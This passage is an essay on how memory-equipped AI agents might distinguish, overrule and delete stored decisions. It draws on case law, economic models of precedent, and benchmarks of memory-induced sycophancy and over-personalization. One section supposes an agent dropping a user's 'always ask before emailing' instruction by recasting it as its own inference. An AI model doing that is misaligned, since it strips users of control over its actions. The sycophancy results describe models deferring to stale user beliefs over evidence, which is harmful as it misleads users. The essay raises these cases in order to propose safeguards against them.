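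Asking an agent to decide again without the difference it relied on can show whether its distinction is honest. If an assistant wants a receipt for a cash fare because there is no other record of the payment, it should not ask for one when a card statement shows the fare. If it would still ask, the missing record was not the real reason. The assistant is then overruling the precedent and should say so.

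A developer can rerun an agent with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge. The developer should repeat the test several times, because a model's answers vary by chance. Counting how often the agent follows or distinguishes each precedent is also useful. An agent that has distinguished a precedent five times and never followed it should consider overruling it. The agent should note each distinction in the precedent's record, where the user can see it.

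### Do models notice when a memory should not apply?

All of this assumes that the model can spot a relevant difference, which it may not learn to do just by predicting outcomes correctly. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) trained models to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They estimated which past cases most influenced each prediction and compared these with the precedents the judges had used. The correlation never exceeded 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match, and models that predicted outcomes better did not match the judges more closely. The models agreed with judges mainly on precedents the judges had applied rather than distinguished. Distinguished precedents made up only about 8% of the judges' citations, so the models had few examples to learn from. These classifiers were simple compared with today's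 agents, but an agent could also guess correctly what a user wants without weighing past decisions in the way its explanation suggests.

For agents with memory, the more common problem is that a memory influences an answer when it shouldn't. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy. The agent follows a user's past beliefs, preferences or decisions when it should follow current evidence or the needs of the task. Unlike in ordinary sycophancy, where a model agrees with something the user has just said, the view can come from a session months ago that the user has forgotten.

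Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a remembered remark that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection of learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The remark reduced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of answers that agreed with the wrong claim from 24.3% to 52.3%.

Another of their tasks tests whether an agent applies a memory only where it is relevant. For instance, a user's taste for concise writing should not lead an agent to leave required details out of a team report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79% of these cases right when it could see the full past conversations. With seven separate memory systems, its accuracy ranged from 28% to 83%. With the two worst systems, Mem0 and LightMem, the share of answers that applied a memory too broadly rose only from 17% to about 20%, so most of the extra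 errors must have had another cause, probably details that the systems had failed to store or retrieve.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two kinds of memory misuse, cross-domain leakage and memory-induced sycophancy. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about an unrelated part, as when memories of the user's schooldays affect the answer to a medical question. In some of these failures, the model applied the user's traits to another person the user had asked about. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 98% for sycophancy.

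These figures exaggerate the everyday risk. The researchers used a search procedure to find memories and questions that make models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three attempts failed. GPT-5.2, the best model on both kinds of case, failed 59% of the sycophancy cases over three attempts but only 36% on a single attempt. The automated grader's pass-or-fail judgment also differed from a human's on about one answer in five.

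Their control experiments are more informative. When five of the models answered the sycophancy questions without memories, they failed about 30% of the time on average. With memories, even the best of the five failed 59% of the time, so memory seems to account for much of the problem but not all of it. The grader saw the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some answers as failures when they agreed with the user by coincidence. In another control, on 50 cases of each kind, the researchers gave models memories from a different case. Sycophancy failures fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, depending on the model, so the content of the memories caused failures, not just the presence of extra text.

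### Choosing the right answer but writing the wrong one

The closest experiment to distinguishing is *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026). It uses 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same but the circumstances change, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, a user who finds food worth ordering only if it is painfully spicy asks what to order. The user is eating alone in one situation, and in the other is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

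Eight models took two tests on each pair. In one they picked the best of four replies, and in the other they wrote their own. The table shows the results as percentages of pairs.

| Model | Picked suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66 | 9 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 11 | 84 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58 | 6 | 91 |
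| GPT-6 Astra | 58 | 18 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58 | 18 | 75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55 | 14 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54 | 13 | 81 |
| Grok 4.6 | 24 | 4 | 92 |

The two tests use different scoring, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But even on pairs where the models had picked the right replies, they carried the preference into both written answers 72–92% of the time.

Some of the failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply recommending ordinary drip coffee, but when writing its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and walk to a better shop later. Lu, Wu and Zhang count the written answer as a failure because it did not work within the user's credit, but someone that particular about coffee might well prefer to wait.

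The researchers also left out pairs in which an answer hedged, such as "choose this if you're alone and that if you have company", though an agent unsure about a precedent could reasonably reply like that. Two people checked the labels on 200 pairs, after the researchers had revised more than half of them, and both confirmed the original labels for 180. Another model graded the written answers, and nobody checked them by hand. The exact success rates are therefore uncertain, but a few bad labels can't explain such a large gap between picking an answer and writing one.

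### Why writing an answer changes the decision

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) tested how four open-weight models handle preferences, such as a favorite tone or nickname, that may not suit a message to a formal recipient. When Gemma-4-31B only had to label each preference "apply" or "suppress", it correctly labeled 99% of the unsuitable ones "suppress". When it wrote the message instead, those same preferences showed up so strongly that a grader scored the leakage at 9.44 out of 10.

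The model might have lost track of which preferences fit, or decided wrongly, or decided correctly and then ignored its decision. Simple classifiers could still identify which preferences fit from the models' internal states as the models prepared to write, so the information was still present. Jang and colleagues then had the models label the preferences and write the answer in one go. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, errors came more often from following a wrong label than from ignoring a correct one.

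To find out why the labels got worse, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to its two options:

score = log *p*(apply) − log *p*(suppress)

They measured this score when the model only had to decide, when it expected to write an answer afterwards, and when it expected to write only the words "Task completed." On the formal messages, expecting to write an answer raised Ministral-3-8B's score by 3.03, while expecting to write the fixed phrase raised it by only 0.11. Since the score is a logarithm, a rise of 3.03 multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 21, which would turn odds of ten to one against applying a preference into about two to one in favor.

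The models still scored suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as reliably as before, but they had become more inclined to apply all of them, which Jang and colleagues call an apply bias. These models have between 8 and 31 billion parameters, fewer than the leading ones. The gap between picking and writing in PairPref suggests that larger models have a similar bias, although that study did not examine their internals.

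### Prompts and designs that help

Telling a model to be careful has mixed results. Xiang and colleagues added an instruction to use memory only when appropriate. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full conversations in context, the instruction improved its performance by 31.6 percentage points on cases where a memory conflicted with evidence. But with every memory setup they tried, the instruction reduced performance by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the agent was supposed to use the memory. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, reducing average performance by 10 to 28 points. It seemed to make the agent more likely to keep an answer that the memory had already shaped.

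The table compares four other approaches by how often models misused a memory and how often they failed to use a helpful one.

| Change | Misused a memory | Failed to use a helpful memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include only memories whose meaning is close to the request | 50 → 0 | 20 → 97 | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| Have another model choose which memories to include | 50 → 31 | 19 → 27 | Pulipaka and colleagues |
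| Group memories under headings such as health and finance | 56 → 47 | 23 → 21 | Hannoon and colleagues |
| Explain that a true preference may not apply (Claude Opus 5, picking replies) | 12 → 4 | 24 → 32 | Lu, Wu and Zhang |

The strict similarity filter works by discarding almost everything, including what the user wanted the agent to remember. Grouping memories under headings is the only change in the table that improved both figures. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got this result in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* by letting a model add its own headings to a fixed list. With the fixed list alone, the models used helpful memories slightly less often. Grouping hardly affected sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. Grouping is also less likely to help with receipts, since the taxi and the laptop both belong under finance.

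Explaining that a preference can be true without applying had less effect when the models wrote their own answers. The share of pairs for which GPT-6 Astra gave suitable answers in both situations rose from 18% to 27%, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse. More reasoning is not a reliable fix either. When Jang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its leakage score on the formal messages stayed at about 8 out of 10.

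The best results came from having the model decide first, in a separate call, and then write the answer with its decisions in the prompt. On the formal messages, this reduced the four models' leakage scores from 9.0–9.5 to 1.1–3.3, and the models applied suitable preferences at least as well as before. The gains were smaller on two sets of more general requests, where leakage scores stayed between 4.5 and 6.2. Jang and colleagues also tried subtracting the measured bias from the score before the model chose a label. On the formal messages, this raised the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral-3-8B suppressed from 15% to 71%, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

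The separate call has to ask whether to apply the precedent, not just whether it is relevant. In PairPref, a model that judged whether a preference was relevant said yes in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, so its answers were little use for telling them apart. Asked separately whether to apply the preference, the model said yes in 88% of the situations where it should and 25% of those where it should not. A receipt rule is relevant to every expense, so an agent that checks only for relevance can't tell which expenses should be exceptions.

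For stored decisions, a builder could combine the separate call with Horty's model. In the first call, the model reads the old record and the new case, then lists which of the original reasons are present and which opposing facts are new. Ordinary software then compares the lists. If every reason is present and nothing new counts against the outcome, the agent follows the precedent. Otherwise it may depart from the precedent, and if the matter is important, it asks the user. A second call then writes the answer, using only the records that apply. These experiments tested preferences and beliefs, not decisions stored with their reasons, so the benefit of this design is plausible but unmeasured.

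The weak point of this approach is the list of new facts, because a model that overlooks the fact that the card record is missing will follow the precedent anyway. A fixed set of questions for each type of decision would make this less likely. For expenses, the agent could always check the amount, the deadline, whether another record of the payment exists, and who would bear the cost of a mistake. For everyday preferences, the eight kinds of circumstance in PairPref are a reasonable starting point: who else is present, the occasion, the time available, who the result is for, the user's role, the resources at hand, the user's physical state, and the user's emotional state.

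## Deciding whether to overrule

Distinguishing leaves a precedent in force, so it is a poor remedy for one that leads to bad answers in most of the cases it covers. If an assistant keeps finding reasons to ask for a receipt while its memory still contains "user does not want to be asked for receipts", it should overrule the note. Courts have had to work out when a precedent is bad enough to overrule, and which judges may overrule it.

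### The English test

In the Practice Statement of 1966, the House of Lords gave itself the power to depart from its own decisions. Gardiner (1966), the Lord Chancellor, explained that following precedent too rigidly may cause injustice in a particular case and hold back the proper development of the law. He said the judges would keep in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law.

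The test, "when it appears right to do so", offers little guidance. Supreme Court justice Rose (2022) cites a professor's remark that no court is likely to depart from a decision when it appears wrong to do so. In practice, judges have used the power far more narrowly than its wording allows. Lord Reid, a judge at the time, advised using it sparingly. He thought judges should very rarely use it to change how courts read legislation or documents, and should not use it where it would upset people's legitimate expectations.

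A recent example is the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), in which seven justices unanimously overruled a 2014 decision known as *Cheshire West*. The earlier case concerned adults who lack the mental capacity to decide where they live. The majority had held that these adults are deprived of their liberty, and so entitled to legal safeguards, if they are under "continuous supervision and control" and not free to leave. The 2026 court found six errors in this test, most of which were failures to consider relevant facts, such as whether the person lives in an ordinary home, why the restrictions exist, and whether the person objects to them. The note about receipts also leaves out relevant facts.

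### Decisions made in ignorance of authority

The Practice Statement applied only to the House of Lords. The Court of Appeal is still bound by its own decisions unless an exception applies, such as the one for decisions made *per incuriam*. The Court of Appeal's *Young v Bristol Aeroplane Company Ltd* (1944) shows how little this exception covers. A worker injured at a machine had accepted statutory compensation and then sued the employer for failing to fence the machine. Two earlier Court of Appeal decisions barred the claim. The worker's lawyer argued that they conflicted with a House of Lords case, but the judges replied that lawyers had cited that very case to the court in the first of the two. If the earlier judges had gone wrong, they had done so with the authority in front of them, and later judges still had to follow them. (The judges added that they saw no conflict anyway.)

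In *Morelle Ltd v Wakeling* (1955), the Court of Appeal again refused to use the exception because it found no overlooked authority and no "manifest slip or error". According to a case summary from the UK Supreme Court (2026), the Court of Appeal recently disagreed with an earlier employment law decision and criticized its reasoning, but still followed it. The employers then appealed to the Supreme Court.

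The exception is useful for agents, and easy to apply with a log of what was in the context window. Suppose the freelancer wrote in January, "I need a receipt for anything over $50", but the assistant's search failed to retrieve that line when the assistant wrote its note in April. The assistant can drop the note as soon as it finds the instruction, without weighing anything else.

The strict English limit should not apply to agents. Under the reasoning in *Young*, the note would stand if the January instruction was in the context window and the assistant misread it. A court accepts that result partly because a higher court can correct it. The only higher authority over the assistant is the freelancer, who may never see the note. An agent should therefore follow the instruction whether it originally overlooked or misunderstood it, and ask the user if the wording is unclear.

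### The American factors

The US Supreme Court uses a list of factors that varies from case to case. In *Janus* (2018), on union fees, the court considered the quality of the old decision's reasoning, the workability of its rule, its consistency with related decisions, later developments, and reliance. In *Ramos* (2020), on jury verdicts, it left out workability. In *Dobbs* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, it used the *Janus* list but replaced consistency and later developments with the nature of the error and the precedent's effect on other areas of law.

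The court used four factors in the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29. By six votes to three it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice Roberts found that every factor favored overruling:

- The reasoning was poor, because it relied on describing the commission's powers as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" when they were really executive.
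- The decision was inconsistent with later cases. The court had applied it only once, in 1958, and had undermined it ever since.
- The rule was unworkable, since judges and litigants had proposed at least five different accounts of which agencies it protected.
- Congress had relied on the decision when it created other agencies, but Roberts did not consider this "legitimate" reliance, because in his view Congress had used the decision to take power that belonged to the president.

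Dissenting judges have long suspected that lists of factors for overruling precedent don't determine the outcome. The three dissenters in *Dobbs* charged that the majority had overruled *Roe v. Wade* because it disliked the decision and finally had the votes. Justice Kagan had written much the same in *Janus*. If they are right, a majority can use the factors to support any result it wants.

*Slaughter* gives the charge some support. The court had spent decades narrowing *Humphrey's Executor*, then counted the resulting inconsistency against that precedent, and it treated Congress's reliance as part of the problem. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, criticizes the court for giving "little, if any, weight to stare decisis". In the court's defense, it had to publish a reason for each factor, which critics can attack. An agent's reasons may go unread, so a list of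 factors in its instructions would restrain it even less.

### Which factors carry over to an agent

The factors are still useful as questions to ask, even if they cannot settle the answer.

| Factor in court | Question for an agent |
|---|---|
| Quality of reasoning | Did the agent record a reason, and does it hold up on the facts of the original case? |
| Consistency | Does the practice conflict with an instruction or with other decisions in force? |
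| Workability | If the agent applies the practice to the same case several times, does it get the same answer? |
| Later developments | Have the user's circumstances, the operator's rules or the law changed? |
| Nature of the error | How much does each wrong decision cost, and who pays? |
| Reliance | What has the user done, or stopped doing, because of the practice? |

Consistency needs a safeguard because an agent that dislikes a precedent could repeatedly decide that new cases differ from those it covers, then cite those decisions as proof that the precedent no longer fits. Whoever reviews the precedent has to check whether the reasons for those decisions were sound.

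The weight given to a user's reliance should also have a limit. According to the Solicitors Journal's *AXA Insurance v HMRC*, two insurers asked the UK Supreme Court in 2026 to let them keep the benefit of a twenty-year-old test-case ruling. Such a ruling would normally bind everyone in the same group of claims, but this one had turned out to be wrong in law, and the court allowed a departure from it. Likewise, a user who has benefited from a mistake is not entitled to have it continue forever, but may need help with the consequences.

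American judges give precedent the least weight in constitutional cases, because only the court can readily correct its mistakes there. Similarly, only the agent can correct a derived rule that the user cannot see, so such a rule should be easier to overrule than a practice the user sees every week.

Two of the English considerations do not apply to an AI agent. The need for certainty in criminal law is not relevant, because the agent does not punish anyone. Judges also hesitate to revise a settled reading of a statute, partly because they cannot ask Parliament what it meant, but an agent can ask its user.

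### Why distinguishing tends to improve the law

Even judges who weigh every factor honestly may do better to distinguish a precedent than to overrule it. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) supports this with a model in which judges must decide when an owner who left a dog off its leash is liable for its bite.

Two facts matter: how aggressive the dog is, *a*, and how crowded the place is, *d*. Both run from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally common. A leash is worth the trouble when *a* + *d* is at least 1, so owners should be liable in exactly those cases. The first judge hears only about the dog's temper and sets a threshold *A*. Owners of dogs at or above the threshold are liable, and other owners are not. This rule wrongly excuses someone who lets a gentle dog loose in a playground, and wrongly punishes someone who lets a fierce one loose in an empty forest.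 The share of cases it gets wrong is

[*A*² + (1 − *A*)²] / 2

which is 25% when *A* is 0.5.

A later judge has to accept *A* but can distinguish cases by how crowded the place was, setting one crowding threshold for gentle dogs and another for fierce ones. Judges may favor owners or victims. Let *b* be the threshold on aggressiveness that the later judge would have chosen if no precedent existed, so that a balanced judge has a *b* of 0.5 and one who cares only about owners has a *b* of 1. When the later judge picks the crowding thresholds that best suit those preferences, the share of wrong results is multiplied by

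*b*² + (1 − *b*)²

This is never more than 1. A balanced judge cuts the error rate from 25% to 12.5% by holding owners of gentle dogs liable only in the most crowded quarter of places, and owners of fierce dogs liable everywhere except the emptiest quarter. A judge with a *b* of 0.8 cuts it to 17%, and a judge with a *b* of 1 leaves it at 25%, but every error now favors an owner.

Even a biased judge usually makes the law more accurate, because distinguishing brings in a relevant fact that the old rule ignored. The bias still determines which side the remaining errors favor, and a single change can do more harm than good. But across many judges, biases in opposite directions cancel out and the gain in accuracy remains. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo Theorem, after the judge's remark that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". The theorem holds if changing the law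 takes judges little effort.

### Why overruling makes the law unstable

In a second model, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, let judges replace the threshold instead of adding to it. The crowding of the place never enters the rule. A judge who overrules swaps the old threshold for a personal ideal and pays a fixed cost *k*, which stands for extra work and the risk of criticism. This is worthwhile for the judge when

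(old threshold − judge's ideal)² ≥ 2*k*

Suppose there are three kinds of judge, with ideals of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and *k* is 0.08. A judge then overrules only when the existing rule is at least 0.4 from their ideal. The biased judges, at 0.2 and 0.8, are 0.6 apart and overrule each other whenever they can. The balanced judge is 0.3 from either of them and leaves both rules in place. If a biased judge sets the first rule, the law swings between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, and the share of wrong results stays at 34%.

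Changing the cost *k* does not make the law tend to improve, because for each judge who would replace a bad rule with a good one, another would reverse the change. If *k* falls to 0.02, all three kinds of judge overrule one another. If it rises to 0.2, none do, and the first judge's rule is permanent, whatever it was.

Gennaioli and Shleifer find one way to avoid this, which is for overruling to be easier for unbiased judges than for biased ones. In the example, if the difficulty of overruling falls to 0.02 for only the unbiased judge, that judge replaces either extreme with 0.5, and the biased judges leave it there. This works only if the biased judges' views are not too extreme. If their ideals were 0 and 1, they would be 0.5 away from the unbiased judge's rule and would overrule it.

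Other sources of moderation do not necessarily improve the law. If large changes are harder to make than small ones, judges move the law only part of the way toward their ideals, so it swings less but is no better on average. Judges who look ahead choose rules that are likely to survive, which are not always good rules. Litigation does not reliably remove bad rules either, because people appeal when they expect a sympathetic court, and that court may strike down a good rule.

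The two models may explain why appeals courts usually prefer distinguishing a precedent to overruling it. But Gennaioli and Shleifer do not model a court that can choose either, so their results can't show which is better in a particular case.

### Do the models fit an agent?

The assumption that overruling takes effort fits agents worst. A judge who wants to overrule has to persuade colleagues and write a judgment, while an agent only has to edit a line of text. In the overruling model, if overruling takes no effort, every disagreement changes the rule. Because a language model's answers vary, an agent that is free to overrule could move software subscriptions from one category to another and back. Making distinguishing easy, however, lets the law improve. A builder should therefore keep distinguishing easy and make overruling harder, for example by requiring a written reason and a separate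 review after the user's task is finished.

The UK Supreme Court adds a hurdle of this kind. Reed, its president, explains that the court has twelve justices and usually hears appeals in panels of five, but convenes a larger panel when asked to depart from precedent, partly so that the result depends less on which justices sit. An agent could put the question to five fresh sessions and overrule only if at least four favor overruling. If each session wrongly favored overruling 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, four or more would do so only about 3% of the time. Sessions that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. Including a different model would reduce these shared mistakes somewhat.

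Shared mistakes also weaken the Cardozo Theorem, which depends on judges having biases that point in different directions. Suppose an agent with a *b* of 0.8 sets the first rule and later distinguishes it. Its errors fall from 34% to 23%, but 16 of every 17 remaining errors favor the same side. An agent biased toward granting refunds would get better at telling cases apart but still grant too many refunds.

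The best rule can change over time, which the overruling model also does not allow for. If a freelancer hires an accountant with different requirements, for example, the old practice needs replacing, however well it once worked. The case against overruling is strongest when the agent has only changed its mind about the same facts.

Gennaioli and Shleifer's solution does apply to agents. They found that the law improves when the people with the soundest judgment can change it most easily. On questions about the user's own preferences, the user nearly always has the soundest judgment, so a user should be able to overrule a practice with one sentence, while the agent should have to do more to overrule one itself.

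### Who may overrule what

Rank also limits which decisions a court may overrule. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formally defines these limits. A court may overrule another court's decision only if it outranks that court. It may overrule its own decision if it meets the conditions set by its legal system. If the precedents still in force conflict, a court follows the latest decision of the highest court.

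*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) illustrates such a conflict with trade secrets. In one case, the owner had taken security measures but had also told outsiders the secret, and anyone could reverse-engineer the product. The owner won. In another, the owner had taken the same measures and told nobody, and the defendant had used deception, though anyone could again reverse-engineer the product. The owner lost, despite having the stronger case. A third case involves security measures, disclosure to outsiders, deception and a product anyone can reverse-engineer. The two precedents require opposite results in this case, and the facts alone cannot resolve the conflict. But if the Supreme Court decided both earlier cases, and the owner lost the more recent one, that decision overruled the other and the defendant wins the third case.

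Rank comes before date in this scheme, as it does when an agent ranks its records by origin. Applied to that ranking, the scheme gives these powers:

| Record | Who may overrule it | What the agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own decision or inference | Agent or user | Withdraw it and record why |
| Preference the user confirmed | User | Keep following it, and suggest a change |
| User's explicit instruction | User | Keep following it, and point out any problem |
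| Operator's rule | Operator | Keep following it, and tell the user if it affects them |

An agent may be tempted to drop an old instruction because it feels sure that the user would do so if asked. Lower courts face the same temptation when they expect the Supreme Court to overrule a decision. In *Willers v Joyce*, the UK Supreme Court considered whether a judge could follow a decision of the Privy Council (the final court for some Commonwealth countries) instead of a conflicting binding decision if it was "a foregone conclusion" that the Supreme Court would do the same. Neuberger rejected this because a strict rule is clearer, judges can disagree at length about what is a foregone conclusion, and a judge who follows the binding decision can let the parties ask to appeal directly to the Supreme Court. An agent can settle the question even faster by asking the user.

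Under Di Florio, Rotolo and Dong's definitions, a lower court also stays bound by a higher court's decision even if the higher court overlooked an authority. An agent should treat its user's instructions in a similar way. If the freelancer gives an instruction and seems to have forgotten an earlier one, the assistant can mention the earlier one, but the freelancer decides.

### Could overruling become a license to ignore users?

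An agent that can overrule precedents might overrule any it finds inconvenient. It could decide that "always ask before emailing a client" was a bad precedent and stop asking. The table rules this out in principle, because only the user can withdraw an instruction, but an agent could get around that rule by shortening the instruction to "user prefers to approve emails" and treating it as one of its own inferences.

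Software should compare the record with the original message it links to, and the agent should not be able to edit the field that names who decided. If the link is missing or the message is ambiguous, the agent should treat the record as the user's decision and ask before changing it. This will sometimes keep a bad inference in place too long, but asking the user can correct that, whereas a user may not notice that an instruction has disappeared.

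Barring the assistant from ever overruling a precedent would not protect users either. The freelancer never asked the assistant to stop requesting receipts. If the assistant could not withdraw its own note, it would have to keep acting on its mistake, to the freelancer's detriment. When an assistant withdraws an inference, it goes back to what the user actually said. A user who liked the old practice can say so, which makes it a confirmed preference.

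Even with these limits, an agent can withdraw a correct inference, and the user will then have to explain the preference again. That is a reason to require more than a slight doubt before the agent withdraws one.

### Weighing the costs of a change

When the agent does have the power to overrule, it can estimate whether the change is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that the old practice is wrong, *n* the number of future cases it would affect, *L* the loss per case from keeping a wrong practice, and *M* the loss per case from changing a practice that was right. The expected gain from changing is

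gain = *n* × [*p* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *M*]

The agent should overrule a precedent only if the benefit of switching outweighs the one-time disruption. That disruption includes correcting old records, confusion, and changes to anything the user has arranged around the old practice.

Suppose the assistant has inferred that payment-processing fees belong under office costs, but is now 80% sure they belong under bank charges. Each fee in the wrong category costs the freelancer $4 of an accountant's time, whichever category is wrong. Switching would cost $150, mostly for relabeling this year's entries. These figures are invented.

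| | 200 future fees | 40 future fees |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from changing | $480 | $96 |
| Cost of switching | $150 | $150 |
| Net result | $330 better | $54 worse |
| Confidence needed to break even | 59% | 97% |

With 200 fees to come, the gain is 200 × (0.8 × $4 − 0.2 × $4) = $480, and the assistant should change the practice. With only 40, perhaps because the freelancer is closing the online shop, the gain is $96, and the assistant should keep the practice even though it is probably wrong. The break-even point is 63 fees. How long the practice has lasted matters only if it has made switching more expensive. Overruling a practice is easier to justify when many costly cases lie ahead. This is consistent with Hathaway's advice to relax precedent where path dependence does the most harm.

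Keeping a bad precedent and dropping a good one often cost very different amounts. Suppose, as in the ranking for review, that the note about receipts has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong note would lose the user $40 on each of ten more purchases. If the note is right, dropping it leads to needless questions, which cost 50 cents each. The expected gain from dropping the note is about $117, and deleting it costs almost nothing, so the assistant should drop it even though it thinks the note is probably right.

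The probability is again the least reliable number. If an agent that claims to be 80% sure is right only 60% of the time, the gain over 200 fees is $160, which barely covers the cost of switching. A builder can check for this overconfidence by comparing the agent's past estimates with how users later answered. Until then, the agent is safer if it also runs the calculation with a lower probability and overrules the precedent only if both results favor doing so.

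Asking is often better than either keeping the precedent or overruling it. With 200 fees ahead, a reliable answer from the accountant would avoid the $150 and 200 further mistakes in the 20% of cases where the old category was right. That saves $190 on average, which is worth far more than the time it takes to write an email. With 40 fees ahead, the answer is worth only about $8. The agent can therefore use the same calculation to decide whether to bother the user and whether to overrule.

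If the agent overrules a precedent, it still has to decide when the new practice takes effect and how to tell the user. Applying the new practice only to new entries can make switching less disruptive, which may be enough to justify overruling.

### What an agent should never weigh this way

The formula assumes that a large enough saving can outweigh any loss. This is reasonable for expense categories, but not for a practice that breaks the law or seriously harms someone else. Suppose the assistant finds that it has been entering the freelancer's family holidays as business travel. If only one trip is left this year and correcting the books would cost far more than the tax at stake, the formula favors carrying on. The assistant should instead stop before the next entry and tell the freelancer what it found.

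The same applies if the assistant has been sending final demands to a client who has already paid, or giving one client's bank details to another. The people harmed never agreed to the practice, and the user's convenience can't make up for the harm. Reliance on the practice should affect only how the assistant helps repair the damage.

The assistant should still decline if the freelancer explicitly tells it to "keep booking the holidays, everyone does it". Declining doesn't overrule the user in the legal sense, because the user never had the authority to permit tax fraud. The assistant should continue to follow the user's other instructions and do the legitimate bookkeeping.

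A builder should keep this category small and define it with examples. A missing receipt, for example, is not fraud, and an agent that treats every doubtful deduction as a crime will be useless to an honest freelancer. Where the law is unclear, the agent should explain the doubt, hold back the disputed entry if it can, and suggest that the user ask an accountant.

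## Removing an overruled decision from memory

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant overrules its note, "user does not want to be asked for receipts", in November and deletes it. The assistant can still fail to ask for the next receipt if it relies on a workflow or summary it built from the note, or on the record of seven months of expenses it entered without asking.

### What one deletion leaves behind

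*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who removed a sensitive fact from the "Saved memories" list in Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but then mentioned it again because the original message was still in the chat history. Deleting messages can also fail to remove a fact. In another example, a user deletes the messages that say they live in Paris, but the model's later replies still reveal the city.

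In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems and found that after a source record became invalid, the agent could still access 70–94% of the affected records, including summaries and saved procedures. More than nine in ten of its later actions used the invalid information.

### Following one error for twelve turns

In *When Errors Become Memories* (August 2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues traced how a single wrong answer affects the rest of a conversation. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, divided equally among six kinds of information: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile facts and routines. At turn 3 they replaced the model's answer with one of two prepared answers, almost identical except that one contained an error. They then followed the error for the next 12 turns.

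The error could spread if the agent saved it to memory or if the user believed it and based the next question on it. To separate these routes, the researchers ran four versions of each conversation, in which the wrong answer went to the memory system, to a simulated user, to both or to neither. Comparing each version with the error-free one shows how much each route contributes.

The researchers tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B. One turn later, the share of ordinary answers containing the error had risen by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for OLMo. Twelve turns later, the increase was only 4 and 7 points, so the error seemed almost gone. But when the researchers asked about the fact directly, the error appeared more often and persisted for longer. A run of normal answers is therefore weak evidence that an error is gone from memory.

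Errors that entered through memory lasted longer than those that entered through the user's questions. With Qwen, wrong preferences lasted longest, mainly because they stayed in memory. With OLMo, wrong plans lasted longest, partly because they changed what the user asked next. Wrong decisions generally faded faster or fluctuated, but this may not apply to the note about receipts, which had turned a decision into a preference.

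The memory's design also affected whether the error persisted. In most runs, the model rewrote a single memory after every turn, and the error gradually dropped out. When the system instead stored each exchange as a separate entry, the wrong entry stayed, as expected, because nothing in that design removes entries. The comparison measured only whether the error was still stored, not how often it affected answers. Separate entries are still easier to trace and correct, but builders who use them can't rely on errors disappearing on their own.

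Finally, the researchers tried repairing the damage three turns after the error. They restored the memory, the conversation or both to an error-free state, then kept asking about the fact directly.

| What they restored | Average remaining effect (percentage points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 | – |
| Conversation | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

Most of the repair came from restoring the memory, but the old conversation could still bring the error back. An agent that repairs its memory in the middle of a session should therefore also state the correction in the conversation, or start a new session. The repair test used only Qwen and the rewritten memory. The researchers also knew exactly what the error-free version looked like, whereas the builder of a real agent has to work that out.

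### Overwriting, deleting, superseding or rolling back

A builder has four main ways to remove an overruled decision.

| Method | What ordinary searches find | Audit | Privacy | Risk that the error returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the record | The new version | Old wording lost | Copies may survive elsewhere | High if other records repeat it |
| Delete the record | Nothing on the subject, or leftover copies | Old decision lost | Good only if deletion reaches every copy | High, since the agent may infer the rule again |
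| Supersede it and keep the old record | The new version, if software filters out the old one | Full history | Poor, since the old text remains | Lower, since software can compare new rules with overruled ones |
| Roll back to an earlier state | The memory as it was on that date | Depends on whether a log survives | Backups keep old text | Lower for later copies, but the rollback also removes good records |

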